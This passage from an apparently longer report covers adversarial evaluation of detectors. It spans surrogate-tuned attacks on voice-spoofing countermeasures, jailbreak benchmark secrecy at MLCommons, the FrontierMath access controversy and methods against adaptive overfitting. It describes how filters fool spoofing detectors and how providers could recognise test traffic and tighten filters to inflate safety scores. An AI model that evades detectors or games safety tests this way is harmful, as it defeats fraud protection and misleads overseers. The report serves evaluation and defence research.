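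The gap between adversarial attacks and ordinary ones was much smaller for open-condition entries. The top five all used wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, two families of speech foundation models, and none of the surrogates did. The gap may be smaller because foundation models make countermeasures harder to fool, or because the filters were tuned on a different kind of detector. Attackers can download both model families, so they could build a closer surrogate than the organisers used.

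The speaker verification results are cleaner evidence of transfer. The organisers chose CAM++ as the target because it differed from the baseline system, ECAPA-TDNN. The next table gives ECAPA-TDNN's EER for telling the real speaker from a clone, for the five filtered attacks whose parents are also in the evaluation set. Against ordinary impostors, its EER was 5.22%.

| Change | Filter's target | Speaker verification EER | Quality EER |
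|---|---|---|---|
| A22 → A31 | Speaker verification | 27.52% → 37.14% | 30.05% → 5.31% |
| A25 → A32 | Speaker verification | 9.96% → 29.30% | 9.15% → 0.80% |
| A26 → A27 | Speaker verification | 15.77% → 34.68% | 20.86% → 1.10% |
| A17 → A18 | Countermeasure | 44.64% → 34.28% | 43.07% → 9.16% |
| A17 → A30 | Both | 44.64% → 41.12% | 43.07% → 3.37% |

All three filters tuned on CAM++ made the clones harder for ECAPA-TDNN to reject, roughly tripling the EER for A25 and doubling it for A26. The increases are just as clear without encoding. These results cover only ECAPA-TDNN, so they don't show how much of the effect on CAM++ was lost in the transfer.

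With A18, by contrast, the filter that defeated both countermeasures also made the voice less like the victim's, and the speaker verification EER fell by 10 points. Wang and colleagues report one exception to this pattern, a rise in EER from 16.97% for A09 to 27.13% for A23. But A09 was never encoded, and A23's EER on unencoded recordings was only 13.33%, so the exception is probably an effect of encoding.

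A bank that uses both a countermeasure and speaker verification would care about the combined result. Wang and colleagues tested two baselines that decide whether speech is natural and whether the voice matches, using a version of detection cost that also counts ordinary impostors. The first baseline joins AASIST to ECAPA-TDNN, and its cost fell from 0.882 for A17 to 0.743 for A18. It did hardly better overall than speaker verification alone, so the drop mainly reflects A18's weaker resemblance to the victim. The second baseline is a single network for both tasks, and its cost rose from 0.560 to 0.722. A filter that defeats a countermeasure can therefore leave the whole login system no worse off, depending on how the bank combines the countermeasure with speaker verification.

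### Would a quality check catch these attacks?

The filtered recordings sound poor, according to an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with some casual listening but did not recruit listeners. They also calculated a *quality EER* by using the predicted rating alone as a detector's score, as they had done with peak amplitude and silence. The lower the quality EER, the better a detector could separate the fakes from genuine speech just by rejecting recordings that sound bad.

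The quality EER was 9.16% for A18, down from 43.07% for A17. On unencoded A18 recordings it was 1.53%, while AASIST performed at chance level. A free, general-purpose quality predictor would have caught nearly all of these recordings. The other filtered attacks were also easy to identify by quality, with quality EERs below 13% over the whole evaluation set.

A18 is therefore a less worrying attack than its effect on AASIST suggests. A bank with a quality check might stop it without improving its countermeasure. Wang and colleagues suggest combining quality estimates with countermeasures for this reason.

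However, the check would not replace a countermeasure. The quality EER was 26.55% over all attacks and 55.96% for A28, a commonly available synthesiser whose clones tended to get better ratings than genuine speech. The check would also turn away customers with bad phone lines. On encoded recordings, the quality EER for A18 was 11.17%, so stopping about eight in nine of the fakes would mean rejecting about one in nine genuine recordings.

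An attacker who expected a quality check could also tune against it. The filters were optimised only to mislead automatic systems, and nobody has shown how well they would work if they also had to sound good. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested alterations to noisy speech that people cannot hear but that ruin the output of noise-removal software. The alterations worked on the model used for tuning but hardly at all on others, even other versions of the same model. Tuning on two of three versions had only a minor effect on the third. This suggests that an attacker may have to choose between good sound and good transfer to other models, but it is only a hint, because noise removal is a different task from detection.

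### Transfer depends on the pair of detectors

Panariello, Ge and colleagues, who introduced the kind of filter used in A18, had already found that transfer is uneven. In *Malafide* (2023), they tuned filters on each of three countermeasures and tested every filter on all three. The third countermeasure used the foundation model wav2vec 2.0. They worked with the 2019 challenge data and tuned and tested on separate halves of the recordings, so the results reflect attacks on speech that the filters had not been fitted to. These are the EERs at the filter setting that ASVspoof 5 later used:

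| Filter tuned on | Tested on AASIST | Tested on RawNet2 | Tested on wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71% | 3.29% | 1.01% |
| AASIST | 12.71% | 15.81% | 0.15% |
| RawNet2 | 1.05% | 21.91% | 0.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 0.04% | 10.54% | 12.30% |

Filters tuned on AASIST worked very well against RawNet2, but filters tuned on RawNet2 barely affected AASIST, so sharing a component doesn't guarantee transfer in both directions. RawNet2 was vulnerable to every attack, so fooling it may be weak evidence that an attack will work on other detectors.

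A tester who used AASIST and RawNet2 as surrogates for the wav2vec 2.0 detector would have measured EERs below 0.2% at this setting and might have called the detector nearly immune. Tuning the attack on the detector itself gave an EER of 12.30%. Some other filter settings transferred better from AASIST, but none raised the EER above 3.63%.

Other kinds of attack transfer more evenly. *FoeGlass* (2026) describes a method that tunes synthetic speech against one audio deepfake detector and tests it on others. In almost all cases, the transferred attacks succeeded more often than speech generated without feedback. For speech from the synthesiser VITS, detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 data resisted the attacks better than the others did, because that data contains VITS samples. Training a detector on a synthesiser's speech can therefore offset some of the benefit of tuning.

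In the largest controlled study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 fake-face detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. They tuned each of 2,000 manipulated images on every detector with two attack methods, then tested the results on all the other detectors. The methods were AutoAttack, a standard package, and CW-EOT, which looks for changes that survive small shifts, rotations and noise.

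The success rates for AutoAttack and CW-EOT count only fake images that the target detector caught before tuning. The attack acceptance rate would also include the fakes that the target already missed. Both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector used for tuning. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, and CW-EOT 19.5%.

Mamede and colleagues then measured how much each kind of similarity helped by comparing pairs of detectors that were otherwise matched. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when surrogate and target shared the feature.

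| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every kind of similarity helped, but how they ranked depended on the attack. A tester who matched only the architecture would have a good surrogate for AutoAttack but might miss much of what CW-EOT could do. If the large effect of pretraining carries over to speech, it would support the suspicion that ASVspoof 5's surrogates were a poor match for entries built on foundation models. The face-detector results are limited because the detectors were trained without any defence against such attacks, each combination had only one training run, and many detectors performed only moderately on fakes from outside their training data.

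### Why surrogate tuning gives a lower bound

Suppose a bank tests its countermeasure with surrogate-tuned attacks and finds that it accepts 10% of them. The bank cannot conclude that a determined attacker would succeed 10% of the time at most. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Fix the detector, its threshold and the set of attacks that the attacker could carry out with a given budget. Call this set *A*, and let R(a) be the long-run share of attempts with attack *a* that the detector accepts.
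2. The detector's worst-case vulnerability to this attacker is the highest value of R(a) for any attack in *A*.
3. A tester who tunes on a surrogate searches *A* for an attack that the surrogate accepts often. Call the result a_S. The target plays no part in the search.
4. Since a_S belongs to *A*, its acceptance rate cannot exceed the highest one in the set:

R(a_S) ≤ max R(a), over all *a* in *A*

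The two sides are equal only if the search finds the attack to which the target is most vulnerable. It usually doesn't, because the search is incomplete and tuning on the surrogate favors attacks that exploit the surrogate's own weaknesses. Tuning on the target removes that bias, but the search is still incomplete, so even a target-tuned attack gives only a lower bound.

The inequality applies to long-run rates, but a test measures only a sample. If the bank tried 500 independent attacks and 10% got through, the 95% interval would be about 7% to 13%, so the cautious lower bound would be 7%. The test attack must also be one that the attacker could really use. If the bank has a quality check that stops A18, the 50% EER for AASIST isn't a lower bound on any error rate that matters to the bank.

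The bank's 10% is a lower bound on the worst-case success rate and doesn't predict how often fraudsters will succeed. Most may never tune their attacks, and their success rate could be well below 10%.

How far the bound falls short depends on how often the two detectors disagree about the tuned attacks. For any attack:

target's acceptance rate ≥ surrogate's acceptance rate − share of attempts that the surrogate accepts and the target rejects

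If the surrogate accepts 90% of the tuned recordings and the target rejects two thirds of those, the last term is 60% and the target accepts at least 30%. If the tester chose a closer surrogate that also accepted 90%, the target might reject only a ninth of those, which would raise the bound to 80% for the same target.

A surrogate and a target detector can classify 99% of untuned speech the same way and still disagree on tuned attacks, because tuning searches for the rare inputs that the surrogate gets wrong. An attack found this way will get past the target only if the target makes the same mistake, which may happen when both detectors learned it from the same training data.

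Tuning attacks on surrogates also limits how fair a shared test can be. Two countermeasures might be equally vulnerable to attacks tuned directly on them, yet one that resembles the surrogate might accept 40% of the test attacks while one with an unusual design accepts 5%. The second would rank much higher, although a fraudster who obtained either one could do the same damage. The ranking therefore partly measures how much the entrants differ from the surrogates. That has some value, since an unusual detector is harder for an outsider to imitate, but the advantage may vanish if the design leaks or becomes popular.

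### Choosing better surrogates

Using several surrogates and keeping the best result brings the bound closer to the worst case. Mamede and colleagues kept the best result for each image. With all 59 other detectors available as surrogates, at least one tuned version of the image succeeded 96.4% of the time. The rate was still 64.5% after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's network design or whose training data included all of the target's training fakes. The average success rate with a single surrogate was far lower.

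However, the stricter pool behind the 64.5% still offers 60 or more versions of each image, and even 60 independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The pool also still includes surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target. More importantly, the figure assumes that the attacker knows which version works. An attacker who can try dozens of versions on the target and see the verdicts might come close to 64.5%, but one who gets a single attempt cannot. Mamede and colleagues therefore describe the figure as an upper bound for their pool of attacks, not as the success an attacker should expect without feedback. It is still a lower bound for an attacker who can tune on the target, because that attacker could use any of the same images and keep improving them.

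Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testers cannot cover every possible surrogate and should deliberately choose some that are similar to the target and some that are not. Similar surrogates are likely to share the target's weaknesses. Attacks built on dissimilar ones are less likely to succeed, but they may expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss. Cox and Bunzel recommend at least one of each and more than two in total, preferably five or more. They propose measuring similarity by comparing two networks' internal activations on the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For common image networks, they suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar.

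This proposal has not been tested experimentally, and its thresholds may not suit speech or text. It also requires access to the target's internals. A bank can compare its own countermeasure with candidate surrogates, but the organisers of a public challenge have to choose surrogates before the entries arrive. They could still choose varied ones. ASVspoof 5's three surrogate countermeasures were a narrow selection, since two have closely related designs and none uses a foundation model.

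*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether a surrogate's robustness affects how well attacks tuned on it transfer, using image classifiers. It ranked 68 defended models by how well they resisted direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and tuned attacks on those. Robustness did not reliably predict transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, but the small sample could also hide a real effect. The result is a reason not to choose a surrogate by its robustness alone.

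A bank that tests its own countermeasure can also tune attacks on the real detector, as researchers do when testing language-model defences. Comparing these attacks with ones tuned on a surrogate would show how much protection the bank gets from keeping the detector out of attackers' hands. For the wav2vec 2.0 detector, EER was about 12 percentage points lower when attacks were tuned on AASIST as the surrogate than when they were tuned on the detector itself.

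## What testers withhold from developers and what secrecy costs

An attack stays held out only while developers cannot train on it, so testers keep parts of the test secret. They rarely hide everything, and the damage from a leak depends on which part gets out.

### What a developer could do with each part

Developers of a chatbot filter can train on the test prompts if they get them, and the filter may learn to block those prompts without getting any better at blocking others. This can also happen by accident, because published prompts end up in the web text that language models learn from. ASVspoof can't hide its test recordings, since each team runs its own countermeasure and sends back the scores. The recordings are less useful to a team without labels, but the team could still work out which codecs the organisers used and adapt its countermeasure to them.

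A team that had the labels as well as the test inputs could cheat by using a lookup table to get a perfect score or, less crudely, by choosing whichever version of its countermeasure did best on the test. Hiding the labels protects a speech test reasonably well, because a good clone is hard to recognise by ear. It protects a test of harmful prompts much less, since anyone can see what a plainly worded prompt asks for.

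Even a bare list of the attacks in a test helps a developer, who can download a speech synthesiser named on it, generate thousands of fakes and train on them. The attack tools themselves help more, because they come with the exact settings and can produce as many labelled examples as the developer wants.

Developers who had the surrogate detectors could tune their own attacks on them and train their detector on those attacks, which would probably resemble the test attacks. They could also make their detector as different from the surrogates as possible, which would raise its score without making it harder to attack directly.

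Whether testers should hide the scoring rules depends on the rules. Detection cost is simple arithmetic, and the organisers want teams to optimise for it. But in tests of chatbots, the scorer is often another language model that judges whether each response is harmful. Developers who had this judge could build a copy into their product and suppress every answer it flagged. The product would score almost perfectly and still give out every harmful answer that the judge missed. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and they rate the severity of this one at 0.9 out of 1.

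### The rules at ASVspoof 5 and MLCommons

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests whole chatbots, including any filters their developers have added. For its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the organisation split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. Each has about 12,000 prompts per language. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run the practice prompts themselves with an open-source judge, or online with the private judge, where they see its verdicts but don't get access to the judge. They can publish only official test results under the MLCommons name.

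The same page describes 1,200 freely downloadable demo prompts as a 10% random sample of the official test. If that is true, a tenth of the secret prompts are public. But the description may just be loosely worded, because the page also lists the official prompts as confidential.

This split stops developers from memorising the official prompts, but those prompts aren't a new kind of attack. Both halves come from the same suppliers, and MLCommons expects the offline practice test to give broadly the same results as the official one. A developer who fits a filter to the suppliers' style should therefore do well on both tests.

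The consortium's jailbreak benchmark has almost the opposite arrangement. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) disguises 264 prompts from the practice set with twelve unnamed jailbreak attacks. The table compares the benchmark's rules with those of ASVspoof 5.

| Part of the test | ASVspoof 5 | MLCommons jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Given to teams without labels | Original prompts in the practice set, disguised prompts private |
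| Labels | Withheld during the challenge, then released | Human judgements of responses kept for reviewers |
| List of attacks | Published with the results | Only the categories published |
| Attack-building materials | On request, for detection research | Kept for reviewers |
| Surrogates | Designs published with the results | Names of the models used to choose attack settings published |
| Scoring | Formulas public | Rubric, rules and error rates public; judge models, prompts and thresholds kept for reviewers |

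During the ASVspoof 5 challenge, Wang and colleagues withheld the protocols for building the attacks and surrogates to avoid "potential data leakage". Such protocols specify the speech a synthesiser is trained on, the voice it clones and the sentences it produces. A team that had them might have transcribed a test recording, found the sentence among those assigned to a synthesiser, and marked the recording as fake without checking the audio for signs of synthesis.

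Hiding the surrogates probably achieved less, because a team that guessed how closely they resembled the public baselines could have built near copies.

The MLCommons attacks are also only partly secret. The testers hide which attacks they chose and how they configured them, but all twelve come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a developer can prepare by training on every well-known jailbreak. For now, the benchmark mainly measures resistance to known attacks. Maple and colleagues plan to draw the original prompts from the official set in the next version, which would make only the prompts new.

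### Overfitting and misuse

Testers withhold material to stop developers from fitting their detectors to the test, and to stop others from using the attacks to do harm. One rule often serves both purposes, but the purposes sometimes conflict.

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, so a tester who finds one that gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot has good reason to tell them at once. But if they block that particular prompt, the tester can no longer use it to find out how the chatbot handles attacks its developers haven't seen. As a compromise, Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers about the general weakness and the safeguard it affects, while keeping the test prompts private. If the possible harm is severe and the developer can't find the flaw from a general description, the tester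 should hand over the prompt, because protecting people matters more than keeping a test prompt that can be replaced.

Secrecy to prevent overfitting can also end sooner than secrecy to prevent misuse. Once testers retire a test, it no longer matters if developers train on it, but an attack that still works is still dangerous. For example, Wang and colleagues have made the ASVspoof database free to all, but they still withhold the protocols for generating attacks, now "for ethical reasons". Anyone who wants the protocols for detection research has to email the organisers.

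Speech testers can publish old test inputs more freely than jailbreak testers can, because the recordings themselves are nearly harmless. A fake recording of a LibriVox volunteer is no use to a fraudster who needs the voice of a particular bank customer, although the software that made it might be. But anyone can copy and use a jailbreak prompt. Publishing these prompts is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

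A table showing which chatbot fails on which hazard would also help an attacker choose a system to exploit. Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each system but pool the results for each hazard across systems. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, so they expect never to publish results for individual systems on weapons of mass harm. Child-safety experts advised that such results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, and Maple and colleagues expect to publish those later.

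Accuracy is the other reason for holding these results back. A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, but the benchmark can't yet calculate full margins. It has just 24 original prompts per hazard, and its judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so any margin would leave out the judge's mistakes.

### How a secret test expires

The ASVspoof 5 attacks have been published, so developers can now train any new countermeasure on them. A good score on these attacks is therefore much weaker evidence that a countermeasure can detect unfamiliar attacks than it was in 2024.

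A test can also become less useful while it is still private. Each score that testers report gives developers a little information about the test, and this information accumulates over many submissions. Systems also improve, and once nearly all of them pass, testers can no longer use the test to compare them.

Running a secret test can reveal its prompts to the developer. AILuminate's official test requires the chatbot to be available through a hosting service or an API. A provider that hosts its own chatbot receives all 12,000 secret prompts in one complete run and could keep them. Maple and colleagues left closed models out of the first jailbreak benchmark partly for this reason. With open-weight models, they could control how long anyone kept the data. They ran those models through Together AI, an outside hosting company, so secrecy still depended on that company.

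Providers can often guess that a test is under way, too. Thousands of harmful prompts from one account would normally set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with providers to let its tests through. These agreements are probably unavoidable, but a dishonest provider could use them to identify the test traffic, then save the prompts or switch on stricter filters for that account.

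MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) uses the scoring scheme of McGregor and colleagues to argue that private tests last longer. The median of 26 benchmarks scored 5 out of 100 for longevity, while AILuminate scored 75. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from experts' estimates of how much each precaution helps, and the precautions that earn points include keeping the judge private and restricting access to the test. AILuminate scored higher because it takes more of the recommended precautions, but nobody has measured how long its prompts stay useful. MLCommons also calls the scheme independent, though several of the scheme's eleven authors also worked on the consortium's jailbreak benchmark.

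### Renewing the test

MLCommons wrote extra prompts for AILuminate and kept them in reserve. It now plans to retire prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working, instead of on a fixed schedule. The measurements draw on *item response theory*, which exam boards use to choose questions. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a system responds safely to a prompt is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

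where θ is how safe the system is overall, b is how difficult the prompt is, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. Take a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0. A weak system with θ = −1 responds safely 12% of the time, and a strong one with θ = 1 does so 88% of the time. If the prompt leaks and both developers train on it, both systems may respond safely nearly every time. The prompt then reveals nothing about which is safer, and the tester should replace it.

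But the same thing would happen if both systems had really become safer. Reserve prompts can help distinguish the two cases, provided the tester picked them at random from the same pool as the prompts in use. Suppose a system responds safely to 98% of 1,000 old prompts and 90% of 1,000 reserve prompts. The gap of 8 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the old prompts have probably leaked. Newly written prompts would be less useful for this check because they might be harder.

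After each change, MLCommons plans to recalculate how well the set covers its 12 hazard categories and how difficult and varied the prompts are. It will use any gaps it finds to write instructions for the next round of prompt writing. MLCommons is still building the system, so there is no evidence yet on how well this works.

Renewing the prompts can also expose them. MLCommons wants to replace its contracted suppliers with a wider group of authors, including volunteers from member organisations and authenticated members of the public. That should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of them. MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt, which would make a leak easier to trace but wouldn't prevent one.

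ASVspoof builds a new test for each edition, which is thorough but takes a lot of work. The fifth database took members of 18 teams two and a half years. Automated methods take less work, and Maple and colleagues point to JBDistill, which regenerates jailbreak prompts to limit contamination. But if the generator is public, developers can train on its output.

### When a developer has the answers

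The best-documented case of a developer having access to a supposedly private test involves FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned its very hard problems from mathematicians and kept them unpublished, and OpenAI paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a record score for its model o3, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still being finalised by Epoch, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

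Many of the mathematicians did not know about the arrangement. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them. That agreement doesn't obviously cover other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the problems, and outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI used the problems in any of these ways.

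Epoch AI now discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. For the benchmark's later collection of unsolved problems, Epoch promises not to give any one organisation exclusive access, and anyone can pay to use the programs that check solutions. Equal access is fairer to competing developers, but all of them could still overfit.

### The case against secrecy

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can remain in a private test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and has made only twelve of its problems public. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June update, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Public benchmarks contain errors too, but thousands of users can find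 and report them. Researchers could look for the telltale silences in the 2019 ASVspoof data because the organisers had released it.

The jailbreak benchmark had a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to find. Maple and colleagues had a rule that they would not test any model used to create the attacks. After running the benchmark, they discovered that Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight systems under test, had written the prompts for one attack. They disclosed this and calculated how much it could affect the results. If the model gave harmful responses to a share R of all prompts across eleven equally common attacks, leaving out the affected attack could lower that share by at most (1 − R)/10, or 7 percentage points when R is 30%.

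That limit covers only part of the problem. The testers had also used Qwen2.5-7B as one of three models for choosing the attacks' settings, so it may have faced unusually effective versions of the other attacks too. To their credit, the testers reported the overlap, but readers can't work out its full effect without knowing which attacks were used.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce the results of a secret test. To address this, MLCommons publishes its methods and keeps complete records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This approach is sensible, but its value depends on the reviews that take place, which so far have included one member organisation's review of the attack code. Outsiders can also choose their own attacks from the published categories and check whether the same systems do badly. They wouldn't get the same numbers, but a similar ranking would be some reassurance.

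Whoever runs a secret test needs to be trustworthy, and good intentions may not be enough. The jailbreak benchmark has an author who lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind, and two of the eight systems it tested are Google's. There is no sign that this affected the results, but it is a reason to include reviewers from outside the consortium. Testers can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test before anyone takes it, then release the test when they retire it. Anyone could then confirm that the questions hadn't changed, but not that they had stayed secret.

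Security researchers have a more general objection to secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, and many engineers distrust any protection that depends on hiding how it works. This is a good argument against a secret defence, because if a bank's countermeasure stops fraudsters only while they don't know its design, a leak exposes the bank's customers to fraud.

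A secret test is different because it doesn't protect anyone directly. If the ASVspoof 5 labels had leaked before the challenge, the countermeasures would have been just as easy to fool, but their scores would have become unreliable. Schools keep exam questions secret for the same reason. But testers also keep working jailbreaks private to prevent misuse, which does rely on obscurity and fails as soon as somebody else discovers or publishes the attack. Withholding the MLCommons attacks may therefore slow misuse only slightly, since most determined attackers can find the originals.

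Open benchmarks are better for much of the research on detectors. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a chapter on JailbreakBench, which covers 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Its attack prompts and evaluation settings are public, so a team with a new defence can run the same attacks as everyone else and see where the defence fails. Other researchers can check the result or find a flaw in the scoring. McGregor and colleagues accept that a downloadable benchmark may speed up progress more than a private one. They recommend secrecy only for benchmarks used to make real-world decisions, such as whether a chatbot is safe to deploy.

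Publication also does less damage when testers tune the attacks against each detector. A fixed set of jailbreak prompts stops being a useful test once developers train on it, but a public procedure for tuning prompts produces new ones for each filter. Developers can still overfit to the procedure by making its search fail without fixing the weakness, so testers have to keep improving the procedure.

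## Limiting what developers learn from repeated scoring

Testers can keep labels and attacks secret and still leak information through the scores. A team submits a countermeasure, sees its score, changes something and submits again. Some changes that raise the score make the countermeasure better, while others only suit the recordings in the test. The team can't tell them apart, so it keeps both, and after enough rounds it has partly fitted the countermeasure to labels it has never seen. How fast this happens depends mainly on whether the team uses earlier scores to design later submissions.

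### Detectors fixed in advance

Suppose a tester has k detectors, all finished before any of them is scored, and n independent test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one detector's measured error rate is more than ε away from its true rate is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance of this happening to at least one of the k detectors is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all k detectors at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

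error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With n = 10,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is √(ln 4,000 / 20,000) = √(8.29 / 20,000) ≈ 0.020. The tester can be 95% confident that all 100 measured error rates are within about 2 percentage points of the true ones. The margin would be 1.4 points for one detector and 2.5 for 10,000, because it depends on k only through k's logarithm.

The number of test cases matters much more. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an AI competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. With so few tasks, the bound is about 25 points even if nobody reacted to a score.

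The cases also have to be independent. The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has about 680,000 recordings, but many are encoded copies of others and all the fakes come from sixteen attacks, so using n = 680,000 in the formula would underestimate the error by a lot.

### How adaptive submissions exploit luck

The bound no longer applies once a team uses its scores to design the next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly it can fail with a team that has no detector at all:

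1. The team submits k lists of random verdicts, tossing a coin for each recording.
2. Each list gets about half the verdicts right, and some do slightly better by luck.
3. The team keeps the lists that scored above 50% and discards the rest.
4. For its final submission, it takes a majority vote of the remaining lists on each recording.

With 10,000 recordings, the lists it keeps are right about 50.4% of the time on average. The vote adds up these small advantages while the rest of the randomness largely cancels out, so the final list scores well above 50%, even though the same voting procedure would be right only half the time on new recordings.

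The table compares the bound for detectors fixed in advance with the approximate gain from this trick, both for 10,000 test cases.

| Submissions | Bound if fixed in advance | Gain from combining lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 21 points |

With 100 submissions, the trick gains little more than luck could. But its gain grows roughly as √(k/n), while the bound grows only as √(log k / n), so the gap soon becomes large.

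Detector test scores are especially easy to inflate through repeated submissions because each item has only two possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions.

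A real team would start with a working detector and guess only where it was unsure. Suppose its detector has an error rate of 5% on 10,000 recordings, and all 500 errors fall among 1,000 recordings on which it does no better than chance. If the team makes 100 submissions with random verdicts on those 1,000 recordings and combines the submissions that happen to score better, it will get about 57% of the 1,000 right. Its measured error rate will fall from 5% to 4.3%, although the detector has not improved.

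Teams can overfit in this way without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 features, none of them related to the labels. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out cases was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had already used the same cases to select the features.

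### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. The tester chooses a step size η, and the algorithm does the following for each submission:

1. It calculates the error rate on the hidden test.
2. If this is lower than the best published rate by more than η, it publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
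3. Otherwise, it publishes the old best again, so the team learns only that it has not clearly improved.

With a step of 1 percentage point, a team can set only about 100 new records, however often it submits. If it submits random guesses, each record is harder to beat than the last, so it collects very few lucky lists of guesses to combine. Blum and Hardt tried combining lucky lists on a test with 4,000 labels. Ordinary scoring became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

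A fixed step is hard to choose, so they also give a version that sets its own step. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose a detector has an error rate of 5.0% on 10,000 cases, and on 2% of those cases either the old or the new version is right, but not both. The standard error is √0.02 / √10,000, or 0.14 percentage points, so the leaderboard would show a new error rate of 4.8% but not 4.9%.

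Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real machine-learning contest on Kaggle through the Ladder, which produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For 10,000 cases, the theorem guarantees only that the best published score is within roughly 15 to 20 points of its true value, whether teams submit 100 times or 10,000. Its main use is to show that the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. The Ladder also prevents honest teams from seeing whether a small change helped.

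### The reusable holdout

The method that Dwork and colleagues propose, called Thresholdout, lets developers ask about any detector they like, including ones that are not improvements. It compares performance on data the developers already have with performance on a hidden set, the *holdout*:

1. A developer asks for a detector's error rate, and the algorithm calculates it on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which itself includes some random noise, the developer gets back the rate on the known data.
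3. If they differ by more, the developer gets the holdout rate with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Developers who don't overfit learn almost nothing about the holdout, so they can query it a very large number of times. In the simulation with useless features, a threshold of 4 percentage points prevented overfitting, though Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires.

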